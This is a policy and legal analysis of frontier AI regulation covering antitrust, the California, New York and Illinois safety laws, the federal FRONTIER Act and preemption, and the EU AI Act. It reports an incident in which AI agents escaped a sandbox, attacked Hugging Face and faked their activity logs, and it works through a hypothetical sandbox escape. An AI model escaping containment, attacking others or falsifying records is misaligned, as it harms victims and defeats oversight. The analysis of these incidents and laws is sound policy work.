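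Antitrust lawyers disagree about how the law would treat an actual agreement among AI developers to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. He relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine, which allows competitors to accept a limit that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow development from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

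The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case shows that technical cooperation can become illegal, but it is an imperfect precedent for AI. The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it.

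### How the law could protect cooperation

The quickest form of protection is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. During the pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But a letter does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

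Section 708 of the DPA offers stronger protection. The president or a delegated official can convene companies to make a voluntary agreement if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The attorney general must first consult the FTC chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement then have a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those brought under state law. FEMA used section 708 in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic.

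An agreement on models that can attack critical infrastructure would fit section 708 fairly well, because the DPA's definition of national defense includes protecting that infrastructure. A general limit on training compute would be harder to justify, although the section is not limited to agreements that increase production. The greater obstacle is political, because only the executive branch can start the process. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, and Kupor argues that an American slowdown would not stop adversaries.

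Congress could create a specific antitrust exemption that also blocks private lawsuits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives partial protection to joint research and standard setting. It requires courts to judge this work under the rule of reason and, for projects that notify the government, limits damages to actual losses. The act suits joint work on safety tests better than it suits an agreement to hold back models.

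Critics fear that a broader exemption would protect the largest developers from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has called the request for one a pretext for building a cartel. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption and found almost no support. Most preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as review letters. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names or numbers, so the answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of expert opinion. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred binding regulation in advance, which would avoid most of the antitrust problem because each developer would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

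## US state laws on transparency, incidents and audits

Three states have enacted binding rules, and developers must comply with each state's rules separately. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state largely rewrote it in March 2026 to resemble California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

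All three laws use the 10^26 FLOP threshold to identify frontier developers and place heavier duties on "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations.

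### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight during internal use. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer could choose weak safeguards and still publish a complete framework. But the developer must follow what it has written, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. The developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

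New York uses almost the same list. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives officials a better basis for rejecting a vague framework. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can make rules and enforce the law. The bill tracker BillTrack50 notes that large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help fund it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports, but SB 53 lets it make rules only to recognise equivalent federal reporting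 requirements.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An engineer on another team who notices a danger does not get this protection, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations.

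| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
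| Office that receives reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who seeks penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
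| Audit duty | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included whistleblower protections and audits, but the final act left both out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's phased start, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes its penalties.

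California's SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report an incident, but would face no civil penalty under the law for failing to do so.

### What an annual audit adds

Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own framework violates the law, but the attorney general has no regular way to find out. SB 315 provides one by requiring audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality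 rules.

If a developer's framework promises to test each model before release for its ability to help build biological weapons, the public in California sees a summary of the test and largely has to trust it. An auditor in Illinois could ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, and check whether the model stayed below the developer's own danger threshold. This makes the developer's promises more reliable but no stricter, because an audit of compliance doesn't have to assess whether the threshold was sensible.

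California has instead started with the auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs the state to set up a process for qualifying and designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models and their safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. Fathom, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

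Neither law adds an audit duty to SB 53. From 2028, California will therefore approve auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois will require audits but have no similar approval scheme. The laws could complement each other, because a developer looking for an auditor for Illinois might well choose one that California has vetted. Illinois would still apply its own test of independence.

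### If a model leaves its test environment

Imagine that a developer above both thresholds discovers at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028 that a model has escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and entered another company's servers. The developer must report this only if it is a "critical safety incident". The three laws define that term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

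- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

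If the model escaped through a software flaw without concealing anything or injuring anyone, the developer would not have to file an incident report in any of the three states. A member of its safety staff could still report to California's attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe the developer's work posed a specific and substantial danger.

If the model also falsified its activity logs, and the developer concludes that a catastrophic cyberattack has become materially more likely, the developer must notify New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 March and California by 16 March. Delaying a formal conclusion would not extend New York's deadline, because the 72 hours also start when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. But New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so a developer that had tested an unreleased model only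 in Texas might argue that the act does not apply.

If the model were interfering with a hospital's equipment, the developer would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

In California and New York, an incident report filed on the state's form includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The public can't obtain the report under either state's public records law. Agencies in both states must produce annual reports on incidents, but the information in them is anonymized and combined. The first official sign of the March escape would therefore probably be a line in a January 2029 report that did not name the developer.

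Officials in both states may share incident reports with other parts of government, even though the public does not see them. New York also expressly allows its office to share developers' summaries of risks from internal use, but the corresponding clause in California's SB 53 does not mention these summaries. They might describe an escape that did not count as a critical safety incident, so Cal OES could receive an early warning and not pass it on.

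### SB 53 in practice

Most of the largest developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, as the legislature acknowledged in the law's text. It is harder to establish how well developers have followed them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk without applying the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied. Because SB 53 lets developers write the standard, a court would be in the awkward position of having to decide what OpenAI's own document meant.

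In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face without express human instructions. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident rule arguably did not apply. Nobody was injured and the damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The exclusion for tests probably did not protect OpenAI, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and it was even harder to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

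Cal OES agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes deception easier to prove but doesn't show how much the risk of a catastrophe had grown. Cal OES has also said that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the text fairly, but the legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers the law addresses, and this incident involved at least the hacking.

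The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and then let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand the missing records. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, but no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

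There is no public count of incident reports, and Cal OES's first annual report is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Whether these laws only demand paperwork

The privacy committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" law that focuses on transparency, and critics conclude that it makes developers produce documents without making AI safer. The penalties support their case, since the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A developer might find even several fines cheaper than delaying a release.

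Supporters reply that legislators do not yet know which safety measures work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society vulnerable to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for later rules by requiring developers to disclose what they do and letting the government check it.

This is a good argument for requiring disclosure before setting detailed technical standards. It is a weaker defence of the current incident rule, which did not require a report on the most informative incident of the law's first year. Checking is also weak in California, because the state does not require developers to be audited. The paperwork objection is therefore a fairer criticism of SB 53 than of SB 315, whose auditors will examine more than the documents themselves.

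Several proposals would strengthen the disclosure rules without dictating how to build a model. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, as well as unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures. They would also let agencies adjust this list and investigate after a report. They warn that requiring companies to report risk assessments can discourage them from doing the assessments unless the law sets a minimum for them. In August, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would require monitoring during training and evaluation, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

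### Whether three laws are too many

Developers object that each new state law adds different duties. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result an "emerging patchwork". Some members of Congress want to replace it with a federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers offer the most advanced models nationwide.

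The texts mostly support the reply. A developer can write one detailed framework for all three states, report every qualifying incident within 72 hours, and hire one auditor. Few companies have to do this work, because the framework and audit duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. California and Illinois prevent their cities from adding further rules. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

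Developers will still have to deal with separate agencies and forms, and Illinois requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments. Officials in different states could also interpret the same words differently, which would be a more serious problem. Cal OES has decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, but its decision does not bind New York or Illinois, whose laws contain the same definition. If a similar incident occurred in 2027, a developer that relied on California's interpretation could miss New York's reporting deadline and face a penalty of up to $1 million.

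## Bills in Congress and the override of state law

Congress could prevent such differences between states by passing a single federal law. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. In September it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill is stricter than California's SB 53 in several respects, but it would stop states from making their own rules on the same subjects.

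### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The bill began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. It covered workforce policy, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The override and the main federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

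Unions, consumer groups and 203 state legislators from both parties opposed the override. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The July bill keeps only the draft's frontier AI part and drops its whistleblower protections. It overrides state law on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reports. This override is much narrower than in the June wording, but it no longer has an expiry date.

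On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a third version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that this version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems largely build their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. By 29 November she had not released the full text, so lawyers can still analyse only the July version in detail.

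### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
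| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; federal registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The state laws lightly regulate start-ups that train a frontier model with investors' money and have few customers. The spending test covers some of these companies, but a research company that sells nothing would stay out of the "large" tier however much it spent, because it would not have $50 million in revenue.

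Under SB 53, a developer decides what to commit to in its safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, so the regulator would have little independence from the department's leadership.

The annual auditor would check whether a large developer followed its framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

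This test could be quite permissive. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives:

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

A verifier could approve the model if they expected it to save several hundred lives through medical research, although many people would consider that chance of a million deaths unacceptable. The Under Secretary could limit such reasoning by setting standards for the verifiers' methods.

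Verifiers would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the developer would then have 14 days to describe its response. The bill itself does not require the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations, but Commerce could require some corrective action by rule. Violations of the reporting and audit duties would carry penalties of up to $1 million each, with every day counted as a new violation, which is a much greater deterrent than the state penalties.

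Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Unlike the state laws, the bill would cover stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on a discussion forum, this would cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. That interpretation is plausible, and it would have made the attack on Hugging Face reportable. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it had not lost control of a model that was still pursuing its assigned task.

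State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue developers for violations. This would matter if a federal administration lost interest in enforcing the law.

### The emergency order

The bill's strongest power lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, and "imminent" means present or impending.

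The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could act without notice if the danger was too imminent. Once served, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days of service unless a final order replaced it. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days, and be renewable only on new findings.

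During those first 45 days, no court could review the provisional order, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order under the bill could end before a judge examined the evidence. A developer that violated an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

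In return, developers would be protected from improvised restrictions. The emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In a commentary on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI criticised the government for relying on legally questionable powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI, without giving the company due process. It called for legislation.

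The protection has a gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. In June, the Commerce Department cited military intelligence risks. A later Secretary could cite the same risks, and the developer would then have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real motive.

### Other bills before Congress

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals that would let other people make the main decisions.

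| Proposal | What it would compel | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Rep. Ted Lieu) | Companies keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development | Congress would impose the pause, which would last until a federal safety agency existed |
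| SAFE AI Act (part of Sen. Mark Warner's framework) | A process for testing and verifying models, and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls | NIST would lead the testing |

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would work well together. The FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order before a system causes an incident, but the order is of little use if the developer cannot stop its own system, and the Act does not expressly require that ability. The AI Kill Switch Act would require it, but would let Homeland Security act only after an incident. A shutdown duty also does little about published weights, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

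Sanders and Casar would go much further, with a ban whose scope depends on their definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models already in use, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. If a model had to meet them all, a developer could release one that met every criterion except resisting shutdown.

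Warner's proposal is closest to existing practice, because CAISI, NIST's testing office, already examines models under voluntary agreements. Its strength would depend on whether developers had to submit their models and whether failing a test would block release.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law. Courts recognise three kinds of preemption.

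In express preemption, Congress writes the override into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services. Courts still have to decide which state laws such a clause covers.

Under conflict preemption, a federal statute can override a state rule without mentioning state law. This happens if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state damages claim over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several safety devices.

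In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add their own rules. Nuclear safety is one such field, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. The FRONTIER Act lists several things states could still do, so a court would be unlikely to conclude that Congress meant to take over the whole field of AI.

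A statute with an express override can set a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal rule. Federal law on medical devices, for example, bars state safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" its own. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states may require more but employers may never pay less. A federal floor for AI would therefore override weaker state rules and leave stricter ones in force.

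### Section 9(b) and the floor applied to an audit rule

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. If Illinois amended its law, SB 315, to require an audit every six months instead of every year, the rule would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It would cover two such developers that spent $2 billion and $800 million on AI over the past three years, though neither is in the federal "very large" tier.

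| Developer's AI spending over three years | Under section 9(b) | Under the proposed floor |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | One federal audit a year | State audit every six months |
| $800 million | No compulsory audit | State audit every six months |

The developer that spent $800 million falls below the federal audit threshold, but section 9(b) still exempts it from the state's audit. The override applies to any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the bill imposes duties on far fewer companies.

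The incident clause is even broader, because it refers to safety incidents involving "an AI model", not just a frontier model. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a small medical model to report dangerous failures. A court could avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which contains the words "frontier AI".

The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could refer only to duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would leave the existing version of SB 315 in force. But the words "adopt or enforce" suggest that the clause also covers existing duties. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) supports this broader reading, because it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court might consult the summary but would be bound only by the text.

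The override would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. During that time, state rules on those subjects would be unenforceable and the main federal ones would not yet apply. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

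A floor would solve most of these problems but create a new one, because somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 48 hours, but only when someone is injured. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition of an incident would be narrower. A court that compared whole laws might strike down the state's rule, while a court that compared them provision by provision might let the 48-hour deadline stand for injuries. Trahan's final wording would need to specify a method or name an official to decide.

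### Attempts to override state law

Congress has already rejected a broader override. In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The moratorium clearly lacked the votes to survive, but the margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it after his attempt to negotiate a shorter version failed.

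President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which is described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws the funds from a federal broadband programme that were for purposes other than building networks.

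The order could not invalidate any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president's instruction to federal officials is none of these. Such an instruction can displace state law only if it uses a power that one of those sources gives the president. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his memorandum did not bind Texas. That case involved the president's foreign affairs powers, which are usually considered stronger than his powers over domestic matters.

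The task force can therefore sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The funding condition pressures states without changing their laws, and it also has legal weaknesses. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but an agency needs authority from Congress to add its own. The government could argue that the broadband statute gives it discretion over the leftover money. A state would reply that rules on AI audits have little to do with broadband.

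On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. The commission suggested that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

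EPIC's objection is strong against the policy statement itself, which does not bind courts or states. The FTC could still make the argument in a lawsuit, but it would have to identify a real conflict between a state law and the federal ban on deceptive business practices. This theory fits state frontier AI laws poorly, because requiring a developer to publish an accurate safety report does not force it to deceive anyone.

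Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's law could have tested the administration's position, but the state rewrote the law before any judge ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices to people. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have helped to weaken the law, but they set no precedent that another state would have to follow.

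The administration has also opposed state bills directly. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told a Utah Senate leader that HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, so other objections may have contributed to the bill's defeat.

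### The case for one national standard

A developer cannot sensibly train one version of a frontier model for California and another for Texas, so a strict rule in one large state affects customers everywhere, including people who have no vote there. The risks are also national, because a cyberattack or a pathogen would not stop at a state border. Federal agencies have the classified information and technical staff to assess such threats. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote Utah's HB 286, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

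Companies also need to know what the law requires. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points to online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the information they can use to do so. Different definitions of AI add to the uncertainty. A large company can hire lawyers in every state, but a smaller one may have to withdraw its service. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, fears that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake the United States, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

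CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models, so it gives little indication of what Congress would save by overriding three similar frontier laws that apply to a few wealthy companies.

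The argument for overriding state law on grounds of expertise and national risk is stronger. No state could match a well-run federal regulator that has access to classified information and can immediately suspend a dangerous model.

### The case for state authority

States passed laws regulating frontier developers while Congress passed none, and the state laws gave Congress examples to work from. According to lawyers Hendrix cites, the June draft drew on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had imposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, none of those laws could have operated, and federal legislators would have had less experience to learn from.

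States can also correct mistakes faster than Congress can. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a proposed three-year override. The July bill's override has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it. If developers found a new way to cause serious harm that the federal definitions missed, only Congress could respond with a new transparency, audit or reporting rule.

Relying on a single regulator also makes the whole system depend on how well that regulator does its job. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to promote American AI could write weak standards, license lenient verifiers and rarely investigate. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules but could not make them stricter.

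Companies might also use the override against laws that Congress meant to leave alone. The 203 legislators who wrote to Congress in June predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the draft in court. The July bill partly addresses this concern by protecting general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, state purchasing rules and children's safety laws. But its broad definition of a developer and its loosely worded incident clause would give a company's lawyers many grounds for arguing that it overrides a state law.

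Alan Butler, EPIC's director, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary conflict preemption to resolve direct contradictions. His position is close to Trahan's federal floor. Developers would object that a floor still lets every state add rules, but a demanding federal standard would give states less reason to do so. A floor seems better for audits and incident reports because a developer can satisfy a stricter state rule without breaking the federal one. The case for exclusive federal control is strongest for emergency suspensions, where contradictory orders from several governments could cause confusion.

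### What could pass in 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. With her November rewrite, Trahan is trying to keep the bill relevant. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If H.R. 9925 has not become law by then, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

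Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. President Trump's position therefore matters a lot. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a federal minimum that preserves every stricter state law is hard to reconcile with that request.

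A broad override like the 2025 moratorium has almost no chance of passing a Democratic House. The superintelligence ban is also very unlikely to become law, because it would need the president's signature or dozens of Republican votes.

Narrower measures have better prospects. The June draft, sponsored by both Republicans and Democrats, included a permanent legal basis and budget for CAISI, and that provision would fit easily with Warner's plan for NIST-led testing. The president may also accept audits and incident reports, because the White House Accord he signed in September already calls for outside auditors and its signatories accepted that its steps might become law. Republicans would probably ask for some override of state law in exchange, so the hardest negotiation would be over section 9.

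In November, House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its more than two dozen members intend to help write and advance AI bills. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some future committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. He had not taken a position on a joint AI committee that his rival supported.

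Congress can also hold hearings and demand documents without the president's approval. This oversight would help legislators learn whether developers follow the state laws, but would not create a federal standard. Meanwhile, the state laws remain in force, and more may follow, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the November elections.

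## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already has a single binding law for frontier developers across its whole market, while Congress is still debating one for the United States. The AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based, so American developers must follow it if they want European customers. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. The duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

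### Which models the chapter covers

AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would pass that threshold a little over two hours into its 90-day training run.

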